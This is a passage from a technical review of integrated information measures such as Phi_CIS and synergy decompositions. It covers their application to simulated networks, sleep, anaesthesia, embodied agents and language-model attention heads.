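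Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, require the redundancy in such a copy to equal the mutual information between the sources, which is 0 for independent bits. Under that rule, the swap consists only of 2 bits of transfer. The 2025 paper's default is the minimum mutual information function, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information the sources provide. Here each source provides 1 bit about the pair, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The transfer atoms are still 1 bit each, but Red→Syn and Syn→Red are also 1 bit each, four other atoms are $-1$ bit each, and Syn→Syn is 2 bits, which is a strange description of two units that only exchange their values.

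The function was designed for Gaussian variables, where it agrees with several other proposals when the target is a single variable. The Gaussian swap has the same problem, because its target is a pair. The result for the 1,053 datasets is more reliable, because the duplication atom does not require a redundancy about a pair.

There is no neutral way to choose an approach. Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 and no consensus. Some have objected to the rule for copies because, if we renamed the target's four states A, B, C and D, nothing in the target would show which part came from which source. Rauh and colleagues proved that with three or more sources, no function can satisfy both this rule and Williams and Beer's original axioms while also keeping every atom non-negative and giving the same result when states are renamed.

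The three versions of Integrated Information Decomposition, from 2019, 2021 and 2025, each used a different default function. Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a function to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, and recommend repeating an analysis with several functions. They repeated theirs with a second function, and the two sets of $\Phi_R$ values had a rank correlation of 0.95 across the 1,053 datasets. This suggests that $\Phi_R$ depends little on the choice between those two functions in data of this kind, but it does not establish which atoms a particular system contains.

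### Does a pair that swaps values integrate anything?

Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, proposes that integrated information theory should measure integration as synergy. He treats the whole present state $Y$ as the target, so that the system's present remains undivided, and uses this definition:

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \min_q I_q(X_1,X_2;Y),$$

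where $q$ ranges over the distributions in which each past value, taken alone, has the same relation to $Y$ as in the actual system. The minimum is the information that the sources provide without cooperating. He also adapts the formula to the theory's own intrinsic difference, which changes some values but leaves the zeros in the next table as they are.

For the swap, $Y$ determines both past values, so fixing how each of them relates to $Y$ fixes the entire distribution. The minimum is therefore 2 bits and the synergy is 0. If both units compute XOR, each past value alone is independent of $Y$, so the minimum is 0 and the synergy is 1 bit.

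The table combines Griffith's values for several pairs, averaged over states, with $\Phi_{CIS}$:

| System | $I(X;Y)$ | Theory, 2023 version | Synergy | $\Phi_{CIS}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies itself | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 copies unit 2, unit 2 is always 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The units swap values | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units take $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 takes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, unit 2 copies unit 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

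Griffith argues that the swap should have no integration because there is no place where its information "comes together". He imagines a brain made of two identical hemispheres that only copy their states back and forth, and doubts that it would have a single conscious experience. He also gives the opposing argument that each node's value is wholly determined by the other, so separating them removes everything that determined either value. The swap is therefore irreducible to its two units, but reducible to two separate streams of information. Griffith finds nothing conceptually wrong with irreducibility to units, but prefers irreducibility to separate streams for a theory as abstract as this one.

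The last row of the table is a problem for Griffith's argument. Unit 1 needs both past values to compute XOR, so it combines information, but the synergy is still 0 because the present pair as a whole reveals each past value. The same is true of every deterministic rule that can be run backwards. Calculating the synergy for each unit separately would give 1 bit for unit 1 in this system and 0 for both units in the swap, which fits the argument better. Griffith considers this but rejects it because it divides the present and can count the same synergy twice.

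$\Phi_{CIS}$ supports neither side. It is 1 bit for the swap, halfway between 0 and 2, because the split model's shared coin reproduces half of the exchange, and this is unrelated to whether information comes together. It is also 1 bit for every other system in the table with a connection between the units, including the one-way copy. The 2023 version gives the one-way copy 0 because it can cut connections in one direction at a time, and cutting the unused direction changes nothing.

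Griffith turns synergy into four measures that also cover the system's future:

- The first takes the smaller of the synergies from the past and from the future, as version 4.0 does. It was 0 in every system he tested.
- The second includes all synergy among the past and future states of the parts, even between one part's own past and future.
- The third merges each part's past with its future first, which excludes that case.
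- The fourth includes only information that disappears if we leave out any single source. It is 0 for all deterministic systems.

The third can be computed now for two or three parts. The second and fourth need the minimum over at least four sources, which remains a research problem.

### Synergy as a distance from a curve

Researchers have also measured synergy by projection, the method behind $\Phi_{CIS}$. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (Perrone and Ay, 2015) splits the mutual information between inputs and outputs by the number of inputs that must act together, without defining redundant or unique information. *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano, 2026) uses a geometric definition of synergy to fill in the missing equations of Integrated Information Decomposition.

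Their basic case has two sources and one target. Let the sources be the past values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the target $y_1$. They project the actual distribution onto two sets. In the first, $x_2$ adds nothing once we know $x_1$, and in the second, $x_1$ adds nothing once we know $x_2$. The projections are

$$q_1 = p(x)\,p(y_1|x_1), \qquad q_2 = p(x)\,p(y_1|x_2).$$

Both constructions impose the first condition, $Y_1 \perp X_2 \mid X_1$, on unit 1, and the divergence from $p$ to $q_1$ is the transfer entropy from unit 2 to unit 1. The causally split model does not use the second condition, because it lets a unit depend on its own past.

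Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano then connect the two projections by a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in log-probability coordinates:

$$q_t(x,y_1) \propto p(x)\,p(y_1|x_1)^t\,p(y_1|x_2)^{1-t}.$$

Synergy is the divergence from $p$ to the nearest point $q^*$ on this curve. Since the projection is orthogonal, the transfer entropy splits into two terms that are never negative:

$$I(X_2;Y_1|X_1) = D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q^*) + D_{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q_1).$$

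The first term is synergy, and the second is what unit 2 contributes alone. The table shows this decomposition for three rules for unit 1. The past values are independent fair coin flips and unit 2 is set by a fresh flip, so $\Phi_{CIS}$ equals the transfer entropy.

| Rule for unit 1 | $\Phi_{CIS}$ | Synergy | Unit 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
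| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

For the copy, $q_2$ is the actual distribution, so the curve passes through $p$ and the synergy is 0. For XOR, neither past value alone gives any information about $y_1$, so the two projections coincide and the curve shrinks to a single point, 1 bit from $p$.

The reference distributions therefore no longer mean the same thing. In the causally split model, unit 2 has no influence on $y_1$, while points on the curve can include influence from both units, provided that it divides into a factor for each. The nearest point on the curve can also change the distribution over past states. For AND, it gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.29 each and the other two states 0.21 each, although all four are equally likely in the actual system. The projection onto the causally split model always keeps the actual distribution over past states.

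Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano present their measure as grounded in geometry instead of in axioms about shared information, but geometry does not determine which curve to use. They still have to choose a definition, now of synergy instead of redundancy. They considered removing only the three-way interaction between $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y_1$, but rejected this because the mutual information would no longer split into a sum. For a single AND gate, Griffith's synergy is 0.5 bits and theirs is 0.27.

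With two present values, they use four conditions, each removing the link between one past and one present value. One of them, $Y_1 \perp X_2 \mid (X_1,Y_2)$, conditions on the other unit's present, as the diagonally split model does and the causally split model does not. The Syn→Syn atom is the divergence from the nearest combination of the four projections. For the swap, this atom and all their other synergies are 0, so the decomposition contains only 2 bits of transfer. For the system that preserves only whether the two values differ, the atom is 1 bit. They use this as their example of an integrated system, although two unconnected units with a shared coin can have the same distribution.

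The method assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, and for continuous data it handles only Gaussian models. The number of atoms rises from 16 for two units to 324 for three. For larger systems, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano suggest calculating only the synergies, which do not require the full list of atoms.

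## What have simulations and brain recordings shown?

Researchers know every connection and source of noise in a simulation, so they can see which ones change a given measure, but in a brain recording they know neither and have to estimate the joint distribution from limited data.

### Linear Gaussian networks

Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on linear Gaussian networks. Four were $\Phi_{CIS}$, $\Phi_{SI}$, $\Phi_{MD}$ and Barrett and Seth's whole-minus-sum measure. The fifth, integrated synergy, is the information that the whole past gives about the whole present, minus the information that the more informative part gives alone. The sixth, causal density, is the average transfer entropy from one part to another.

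In their smallest network, each of two units takes 0.4 times the sum of both past values and adds noise with variance 1. The noise in the two units has correlation $c$, as it would if part of it came from a common source. The formulas give these values in bits:

| Measure | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information $I(X;Y)$ | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| $\Phi_{CIS}$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $\Phi_{SI}$ | 0.30 | 1.24 |
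| Whole minus sum | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| $\Phi_{MD}$ | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Integrated synergy | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.02 |

$\Phi_{CIS}$ stays the same because the noise correlation cancels out of its formula. In both the actual system and the split version, the correlation multiplies the error variance of the units' sum by $1+c$ and that of their difference by $1-c$. Stronger connections raise both $\Phi_{CIS}$ and the mutual information.

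Mediano and colleagues wanted a measure of dynamical complexity, meaning that a system acts as one while its parts still behave differently from each other. Correlated noise makes the parts more alike, so the measure should fall as $c$ rises and increase with the strength of the connections. They favour integrated synergy, $\Phi_{MD}$, and causal density, which all do both. By that standard the constancy of $\Phi_{CIS}$ is a defect, but it is reasonable for a measure of cross-influence, since the connections are equally strong in both columns.

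They then tested networks of eight units, taking the lowest value of each measure over divisions into equal halves. Noise correlation $c$ had a weaker effect here. In a network that a genetic algorithm had tuned for high whole-minus-sum Φ, $\Phi_{CIS}$ and integrated synergy even rose slightly with $c$.

To study the effect of layout, they compared six networks with uncorrelated noise. One was fully connected, two were tuned by the genetic algorithm, and three were rings. The first ring passed signals one way, the second passed them both ways, and the third was a two-way ring with two long-range shortcuts. They rescaled the weights so that the most persistent pattern of activity in each network kept 0.9 of its strength from one step to the next.

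$\Phi_{CIS}$ was highest for the one-way ring and lowest for the fully connected network. The rescaling accounts for much of this difference. In the one-way ring, each unit passes on 0.9 of its value, all eight independent patterns of activity persist equally well, and the mutual information is 9.6 bits. In the fully connected network, the rescaling shrinks each link to 0.13. Only the average of the eight units persists strongly, so the mutual information, which is an upper bound on $\Phi_{CIS}$, is 1.3 bits. When the persistence is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the two tuned networks have the highest whole-minus-sum Φ.

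$\Phi_{CIS}$ also ranked the six networks in the same order as plain mutual information did. That order does not resemble a ranking by small-world index, which is high for networks that combine tight local clusters with short paths. Mediano and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.4 between the two kinds of ranking, although the orders they print give −0.2 for $\Phi_{CIS}$. With only six networks, both figures are compatible with no relation.

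Their last test used random networks, 50 for each combination of connection density and noise correlation. $\Phi_{CIS}$ rose markedly with density, while every other measure of integrated information was highest at an intermediate density. When they plotted the measures against the average correlation between units, however, $\Phi_{CIS}$ peaked in the middle range, as did the three measures they favoured. The evidence against $\Phi_{CIS}$ as a measure of complexity is therefore mixed, and all of it comes from small linear Gaussian systems. Mediano and colleagues ask for tests on discrete and non-Gaussian systems.

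### Binary networks

Langer and Ay ran such a test with Ising models, networks whose units take the values $-1$ and $1$. Each unit's next value depends on a weighted sum of all the current ones:

$$p(y_j|x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta\sum_i v_{ij}x_iy_j}}.$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$. At small $\beta$ the units are almost independent, and as $\beta$ grows the weights determine their behaviour more strictly. Nothing outside the network acts on the units, so $\Phi_T$ equals $\Phi_{SI}$, and the correct strength of the cross-influences is available for comparison. Langer and Ay used one set of weights for each network size, so their results illustrate patterns but provide little evidence of how often they occur.

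With two units, all the measures stayed below the mutual information. $\Phi_{CIS}$ and $\Phi_{CII}$ agreed except between $\beta = 15$ and $\beta = 25$, where $\Phi_{CII}$ was larger even when the hidden source had 92 values. Langer and Ay treated any difference above $5\times10^{-7}$ as real, and they took this one as a hint that the two split models differ.

The models do differ, as Bell's theorem shows, but the gap in this network must be a numerical error. The network is symmetric between the two values, so reversing every unit at both moments leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Some nearest member of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ has the same symmetry, because an equal mixture of any nearest member and its mirror image is also in the model and at least as close. If we write 0 for $-1$, the two present values in this member are as likely to agree after 00 as after 11, and as likely to agree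 after 01 as after 10.

In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that a shared source can explain the behaviour of two binary units that satisfy the no-signalling conditions if they pass a test. The sum of the units' probabilities of agreement for any three of the four past states, minus the probability for the fourth, must lie between 0 and 2. When the four probabilities come in equal pairs, the result is always twice one of them, so the units pass. The nearest member of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ therefore also lies in $\mathcal{M}_{CII}$, and $\Phi_{CIS} = \Phi_{CII}$ for this network at every $\beta$.

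The argument does not extend to three units, where Langer and Ay found a more visible gap. In that network, $\Phi_{DS}$ began to fall near $\beta = 1.1$ while the other measures were still rising.

With five units, $\Phi_{SI}$ exceeded the mutual information, as it had in Kanwal and colleagues' five-unit networks. $\Phi_{CII}$ therefore understated the total cross-influence. Langer and Ay left $\Phi_{CIS}$ out of this comparison because it took too long to compute, but it can't exceed $\Phi_{CII}$, so it would understate the total at least as much.

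### Network shape in larger systems

In *Information integration in large brain networks*, Daniel Toker and Friedrich Sommer calculated $\Phi_{CIS}$ for networks of 100 coupled oscillators. They started with a lattice, where each oscillator is linked only to its neighbours, and rewired a growing share of the links at random. They made 50 networks at each of 19 rewiring rates and simulated 25,000 time points for each.

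$\Phi_{CIS}$ rose with global efficiency, which is high when a short path joins any two units (rank correlation 0.91), and fell with modularity, the degree to which a network separates into clusters (−0.90). Brain network researchers had long assumed both relations. But rewiring that raises efficiency also lowers modularity, so the simulation can't show which of the two matters. Toker and Sommer also kept the coupling between oscillators fixed instead of rescaling each network as Mediano and colleagues did. They did not report whether mutual information followed the same curve.

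### Monkey cortex

The same paper applies $\Phi_{CIS}$ to one minute of recordings from each of two awake, resting macaques, Chibi and George, made with 125 electrodes on the surface of the left cortex. The estimate assumes Gaussian signals, for which $\Phi_{CIS}$ is a form of Granger causality, and the data approximately satisfied this assumption. A model of 125 channels requires 23,500 covariances, all estimated from that one minute.

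In both animals, the division with the lowest normalized $\Phi_{CIS}$ separated sensory areas at the back of the cortex from association areas at the front. Toker and Sommer checked the result against 100 scrambled versions of the data. $\Phi_{CIS}$ was higher in the real data, and the divisions found in the scrambled data resembled the real one no more than expected by chance.

The result is firmer for George than for Chibi. In George's data, a ten-day random search found no division with a lower value than the front-back one. In Chibi's, it found two that were lower by 0.0002 bits, and they were unlike each other and unlike the front-back division. Several very different divisions of Chibi's cortex therefore give almost the same value, which makes it hard to single one out.

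Someone who computes $\Phi_{CIS}$ from a recording must also choose the time step between past and present. Toker and Sommer chose the step that gave the highest value, about 100 milliseconds for these monkeys, and noted that it roughly matches the timescale of conscious perception in humans. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* reports a different analysis of recordings from an awake monkey, in which $\Phi_{MD}$ peaked at about 20 milliseconds. Mutual information only fell as the step grew longer, so it had no peak to single out a timescale. The difference between 20 and 100 milliseconds makes the match with perception less impressive, though the two measures need not peak at the same step.

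The choice of time step can even reverse a finding. In *Integrated information in the EEG of preterm infants*, Isler, Stark and colleagues (2018) computed a version of the whole-minus-sum measure from scalp recordings at 21 time steps, from 4 milliseconds to 6 seconds. The average was negative at steps below about 400 milliseconds and positive above. The measure tended to be lower in active sleep (the infant form of dreaming sleep) than in quiet sleep at steps between 200 and 500 milliseconds, but higher at steps over 800 milliseconds.

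### Falling asleep

Onoda and Akama (2024), in *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, tested the prediction that integrated information falls as people lose consciousness. They calculated $\Phi_{CIS}$, which they call $\Phi_G$, and compared it with mutual information. Their sleep data came from 33 healthy volunteers who lay in a brain scanner for several 15-minute sessions while electrodes tracked their sleep stage.

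Because the measure needs long recordings, Onoda and Akama sorted whole sessions into groups instead of cutting them at each change of stage. There were three groups: 79 sessions that were mostly waking, 64 mostly in N1 (the lightest sleep) and 46 mostly in N2 (somewhat deeper). The groups also include time in other stages. Only 65% of the time in the N2 group was N2 sleep, and most of the rest was N1.

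Onoda and Akama next reduced the number of regions, because the calculation requires a lot of computing. They divided the cortex into 100 regions and looked for the complex, the core of regions with strong connections in both directions, in a separate set of scans from 957 people at rest and during seven tasks. Thirty-five regions, mostly frontal, parietal and visual, belonged to the core in all eight conditions. Onoda and Akama then calculated both measures for the sleep sessions, within these 35 regions and within an equal number of regions that rarely belonged to the core.

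The scanner took one image every 2.13 seconds, and at that rate neither measure differed between waking and sleep. Onoda and Akama also interpolated the signals to 1.39 samples per second to match the other scans. In the interpolated data, $\Phi_{CIS}$ was 0.65 lower in the N2 group than in the waking group (95% interval 0.18 to 1.14). Mutual information did not differ significantly.

Onoda and Akama read this as support for the theory, since the measure of influence between regions fell and the one that includes each region's influence on itself did not. There are several reasons for caution:

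- **Interpolation adds no information.** It fills the gaps with values computed from the neighbouring images, and a model of the step from one sample to the next then partly describes the interpolation itself. Onoda and Akama acknowledge that scans with a faster sampling rate are necessary to rule this out.
- **The fall was not specific to the core.** $\Phi_{CIS}$ fell by 0.70 in the regions outside it, and its level was about the same inside and outside. Mutual information, by contrast, was higher inside.
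- **The core hardly matched the sleep data.** Its layout had a correlation of only 0.19 with that of the waking sessions, and only after interpolation.
- **The sessions are short.** Fifteen minutes give about 420 images. If 35 regions had no influence on one another and each counted as a separate part, random error in the 1,190 connection weights would still produce an average $\Phi_{CIS}$ of about 2 bits. This inflation affects waking and sleep alike, so it need not create a difference, but it is larger than the effect.

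They also did not test whether the change in $\Phi_{CIS}$ differed from the change in mutual information. A significant change in one measure but not the other does not establish that the two measures behave differently.

### Anaesthesia

In rats, the same measure changed in the opposite direction. In *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024) recorded from electrodes under the skull while the animals were awake and then under propofol, sevoflurane or ketamine. Seven rats received all three drugs and one received only propofol and sevoflurane. For each rat and condition, they analysed 80 four-second segments from 14 channels, sampled at 500 Hz, and estimated $\Phi_{CIS}$ with the Gaussian formula.

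The two measures of spontaneous activity that best distinguished waking from propofol and sevoflurane anaesthesia were $\Phi_{CIS}$ and Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is high when a signal has few repeated patterns. But the measures of integrated information generally rose under these drugs, although integrated information theory predicts a fall.

Nilsen and colleagues also calculated the perturbational complexity index by sending a brief electrical pulse into the cortex and measuring how complex the response was. The index is high in waking people and low under anaesthesia that removes consciousness. In the rats, it tended to be low when the measures of integrated information were high. The responses to the pulses suggest that anaesthesia disrupts communication across the cortex, which is the opposite of what the spontaneous activity suggests.

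One proposed explanation is that deeper structures such as the thalamus drive the cortex during anaesthesia. $\Phi_{CIS}$ is vulnerable to this because it counts a delayed outside signal as influence between regions. Using a pulse delivered by the experimenter avoids this problem.

Lempel-Ziv complexity would have distinguished the two states equally well, and it is simpler because it requires neither a Gaussian model of the connections nor a search for the best partition. The rise also appeared in other measures of integrated information, so it is not specific to the causally split model.

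Most other recent studies use different measures, so their results do not settle what $\Phi_{CIS}$ would show. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* computes $\Phi_R$, the revised whole-minus-sum measure, for each pair of regions in brain scans of 15 humans, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. The average over pairs fell under every anaesthetic except the combination of medetomidine and isoflurane in mice.

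The macaques and marmosets received propofol and sevoflurane, the two drugs under which $\Phi_{CIS}$ rose in rats. The studies differ in species, signal, time step and measure. Unlike $\Phi_{CIS}$, $\Phi_R$ includes information that a pair of regions stores jointly. Calculating both measures on the same recordings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) also uses $\Phi_R$ to search living networks of neurons for their most integrated subset, the one that is hardest to cut in two. It reports the size of this subset at the time step where $\Phi_R$ is highest.

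*Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) describes a study in which Afrasiabi and colleagues (2021) recorded brain activity in macaques during waking, sleep, anaesthesia and arousal by electrical stimulation of the thalamus. $\Phi_{MD}$ identified the animals' state better than entropy or mutual information did, and was the only one of the three to track the finer changes that the stimulation produced.

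Two studies calculated integrated information theory's own version 3.0 measure from brain recordings. *An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI* (2023) studied 17 people under propofol sedation. The measure closely followed their level of consciousness in the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks, which support functions such as planning and directing attention, but behaved differently in other networks. *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal* (2021) found that the measure fell significantly under anaesthesia in 12 of 13 fruit flies.

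## What do these measures say about artificial systems?

The programmer of a simulated agent knows every influence on its controller and can rebuild the agent without some of its connections. Langer and Ay used both facts in experiments with small agents that must drive along a racetrack without touching its walls. Each agent has two sensors, which detect only whether they touch a wall, two controller units and two motor units. All six are binary. Since nothing unobserved acts on the controller, the experiments use $\Phi_T$, the measure for systems whose outside influences are known.

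### Agents whose bodies do part of the work

Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, varied the length of the agent's sensors. For each length, they calculated the behaviour most likely to keep the agent off the walls for two more moves, starting the search from 100 random points. They then compared $\Phi_T$ with **morphological computation**, the work that the body's interaction with the world does in place of the brain. They measured it by how much information the current sensor readings give about the next ones when the action is known.

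As the sensors grew longer, morphological computation rose and $\Phi_T$ fell. $\Phi_T$ was highest for the agents with the shortest sensors, but their controllers had almost no effect on the motors, because these agents reacted directly to their sensors. Langer and Ay also built agents whose controllers had no connection to the motors, and $\Phi_T$ fell with sensor length in the same way. The search can't improve a controller that doesn't affect survival, so this trend probably comes from the changing statistics of the sensor readings. Langer and Ay concluded that researchers can't judge from $\Phi_T$ alone how much a controller matters for behaviour, and also have to measure the information flowing into and out of it.

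### Agents that learn

In their next experiment in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) trained agents for 20,000 steps, with 1,000 random starting points for each sensor length and type of agent. The success rate is the share of steps in which the agent was not stuck at a wall. One type of agent had direct access to the statistics of its environment, while another had to learn its own model for predicting the next sensor readings.

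In the best third of the learning agents, $\Phi_T$ rose during the first 400 steps and then fell to between 0.05 and 0.15. In the others it stayed between about 0.3 and 0.38. Langer and Ay suggest that an agent has to integrate information while its model of the world is still wrong, and can rely more on its body once the model is right.

To test whether the agents needed this integration, they also built agents with split controllers, in which neither controller unit receives input from the other.

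| Type of agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 7.95% |
| Learns a model, split controller | 8.01% |
| Learns a model, complete controller | 15.21% |
| Given the environment's statistics, split controller | 33.69% |
| Given the environment's statistics, complete controller | 33.83% |

After the researchers removed the connections, the learning agents lost nearly all their gains over random movement, while agents that already knew the statistics lost almost nothing. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the connections themselves. But a split controller has fewer adjustable probabilities, so part of the loss may come from its smaller capacity rather than the lack of integration itself.

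### Agents that minimize free energy

Langer and colleagues then studied agents that follow *active inference*, a theory in which perception, learning and action all serve to reduce **free energy**. In their experiment, free energy is the agent's surprise at its next observation, $-\log q(o_t)$, where $q(o_t)$ is the probability the agent assigned to that observation. Some theorists had suggested that minimizing free energy might maximize integrated information.

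Each agent had an internal model of the world whose hidden state consisted of $n$ binary units. Langer and colleagues ran 1,000 agents for each of $n = 2$, 3 and 4, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated $\Phi_T$ for the model's units, with the agent's actions as the outside influence. From step 25,000 on, they correlated the measures across agents every 1,000 steps and averaged the correlations.

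Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher $\Phi_T$, and the relation grew stronger with model size. At $n = 4$ the rank correlation was strongly negative. The measure from version 3.0 of integrated information theory showed a similar but weaker trend. Langer and colleagues correlated the theory's measures with the surprise at each observation. The correlations were between 0 and about −0.3 for version 3.0, between 0 and about −0.2 for version 4.0's Φ, and around 0 for version 4.0's "system phi", which measures how far a system is irreducible as one unit.

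Multiinformation, which measures all the statistical dependence among the model's observations, states and actions, correlated with free energy about as strongly as $\Phi_T$ did, and plain entropies of the model correlated most strongly. The correlation between $\Phi_T$ and free energy therefore does not show that cross-influence in particular improves prediction. The simplest reading is that a model with more structure predicts better, and that $\Phi_T$ is one of several quantities that increase with structure.

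Free energy was also almost uncorrelated with success rate (0.01, −0.08 and −0.11 for the three sizes), so agents that predicted well did not necessarily drive well. A few agents had very low free energy but were almost always stuck at a wall, where the next observation is presumably easy to predict. This resolves an apparent conflict with the earlier experiment, in which successful agents had low $\Phi_T$, because that experiment measured the controller of agents that avoided walls, while this one measured the world model of agents that predicted their observations.

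The agents also ended up repeating a single turn when they learned every part of their model at once, so Langer and colleagues supplied the relation between hidden states and observations from sampled data. Kearney's *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) offers a mathematical reason to expect a link between the two theories. It derives the cause and effect distributions of version 3.0 from a principle of maximum entropy over a system's possible histories, and shows that in certain models the resulting information equals prediction error.

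### Choices that decide the value for a neural network

The units and the length of a time step are obvious in the racetrack agents. In a large neural network, the researcher has to choose both, and either choice can change Φ from zero to a positive number.

We can describe a network's activity in many coordinate systems, and $\Phi_{CIS}$ can differ between them. In a Gaussian pair where each unit receives 0.9 times the other's last value plus independent noise, $\Phi_{CIS}$ is at least 1.2 bits. If we instead describe the pair by the sum and the difference of the two values, the next sum is 0.9 times the last sum plus noise, and the next difference is −0.9 times the last difference plus noise. Neither affects the other, so $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 0. Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce many variables to a few, doesn't settle which description to use, because the original units are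 uncorrelated and have equal variance.

$\Phi_{CIS}$ lets each unit depend on its own past without counting this as integration. In a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, a unit's own past is its previous value. In a layered network, we could treat one layer as the past and the next as the present, but then we have to choose which neuron in the second layer continues which neuron in the first. Suppose each layer has two neurons and the second layer copies the first. If each neuron copies the neuron with the same number, $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 0. If we exchange the two numbers in the second layer, each neuron copies the neuron with the other number and $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 1 bit, although the wiring hasn't changed.

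Language models raise a similar problem. They process text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains **attention heads**, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head's output enters the calculation only after the head has finished, so at the next token it can directly affect later layers, but it can affect the same head only through the token the model chooses.

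The value of $\Phi_{CIS}$ depends on the time step. Two units that swap values at every step have a $\Phi_{CIS}$ of 1 bit, but if they are observed at every second step, they appear to keep their values and $\Phi_{CIS}$ falls to 0. In a language model, if one step is one token, all the influence of earlier layers on later ones within that token happens inside the step. It then appears as dependence among present values, which the causally split model does not constrain. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) shows that changing the time step can also reorder systems by their whole-minus-sum Φ, and that neither this measure nor the revised version $\Phi_R$ follows the strength of the interaction between the parts.

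**Randomness.** Given its input, a trained network usually computes its activity deterministically. The probabilities in Φ must then come from somewhere else: from a range of inputs, from the random choice of each next token, or from noise that the researcher adds. For continuous values the choice is unavoidable. If unit 1 takes the last value of unit 2, which has variance 1, plus independent noise of variance $v$, then

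$$\Phi_{CIS} = \tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac1v\Big).$$

This is 0.5 bits at $v = 1$, 3.3 bits at $v = 0.01$, 6.6 bits at $v = 0.0001$, and infinite without noise. A finite value for a deterministic continuous network therefore depends on the noise or rounding as well as on the connections.

### Language models

Recent studies of language models do not calculate $\Phi_{CIS}$. The most extensive, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), uses Integrated Information Decomposition. Its units are attention heads or, in one model, *experts*, which are sub-networks that the model uses selectively for each token. Each model wrote 100-token answers to prompts from six categories, ranging from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. At each token, the researchers reduced each unit's output vector to a single number,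 its length. For every pair of units, they then calculated two of the decomposition's 16 atoms: Syn→Syn, information that stays available only from the pair together, and Red→Red, information that stays available from either unit.

In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to the human brain, where synergy is higher in association areas than in sensory and motor areas. In Pythia, which has public snapshots from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone.

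They also intervened:

- Switching off the most synergistic units first changed the models' predictions more than switching off units in random order.
- Adding noise to the top quarter of synergistic heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.
- In a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning that updated only the more synergistic half of the heads worked better than updating the redundant half or a random half. Supervised training, in which the model imitates example solutions, showed no such difference.

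These experiments show that the chosen heads matter, but they don't isolate synergy as the reason. The synergistic heads lie mostly in the middle layers, while the comparison groups came from the whole model or from its redundant heads. A comparison with less synergistic heads at the same depth would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a single number can't capture what a head's output contains, and that they left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a model's parameters.

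The atom they use also limits what the results show about influence between heads. A source shared by two unconnected units can produce Syn→Syn, and $\Phi_{CIS}$ doesn't respond to it. All the heads in a model respond to the same text, so they share a source. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) states that the study measured redundancy by the minimum mutual information function, which assigns Syn→Syn information even to the swap. The same paper explains that the analysis covers only pairs because a full decomposition over all the heads is intractable.

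*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method. Its units are either heads or whole layers, and it uses a step of one token and a Gaussian estimate. It excludes pairs with fewer than five time steps, but five is still very few for estimating the ten variances and covariances of two units at two moments.

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) used integrated information theory's own formulas as a reward in training. They reduced the model's internal representation of each token to a few numbers, converted each number to 0 or 1 depending on whether it was above the mean, and treated each pair of consecutive tokens as one transition of a small binary system. They could calculate the theory's Φ for at most three units, and training with it as the reward helped little. They then switched to *intrinsic information*,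 which measures only how strongly a state specifies its causes and effects, and used four or five units.

With four units, answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, were 31% shorter than the original model's, and accuracy rose from 17% to 23%. Training the same model only for correct answers raised accuracy to 40%, but shortened the answers by just 10%. The reward therefore seems to have favoured shorter answers and limited the gain in accuracy.

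This value describes a sequence of simplified representations, not the network that produced them. Akbari and colleagues counted transitions in the text that the model happened to write, whereas the theory requires setting the system to each of its states. Five binary units have 1,024 transition probabilities to estimate, but a typical answer to the mathematics questions has only about 2,000 tokens. They also assumed that every unit was connected to every other. They say a high value would not make the model conscious, although they also describe the reward as the model's consciousness of each token.

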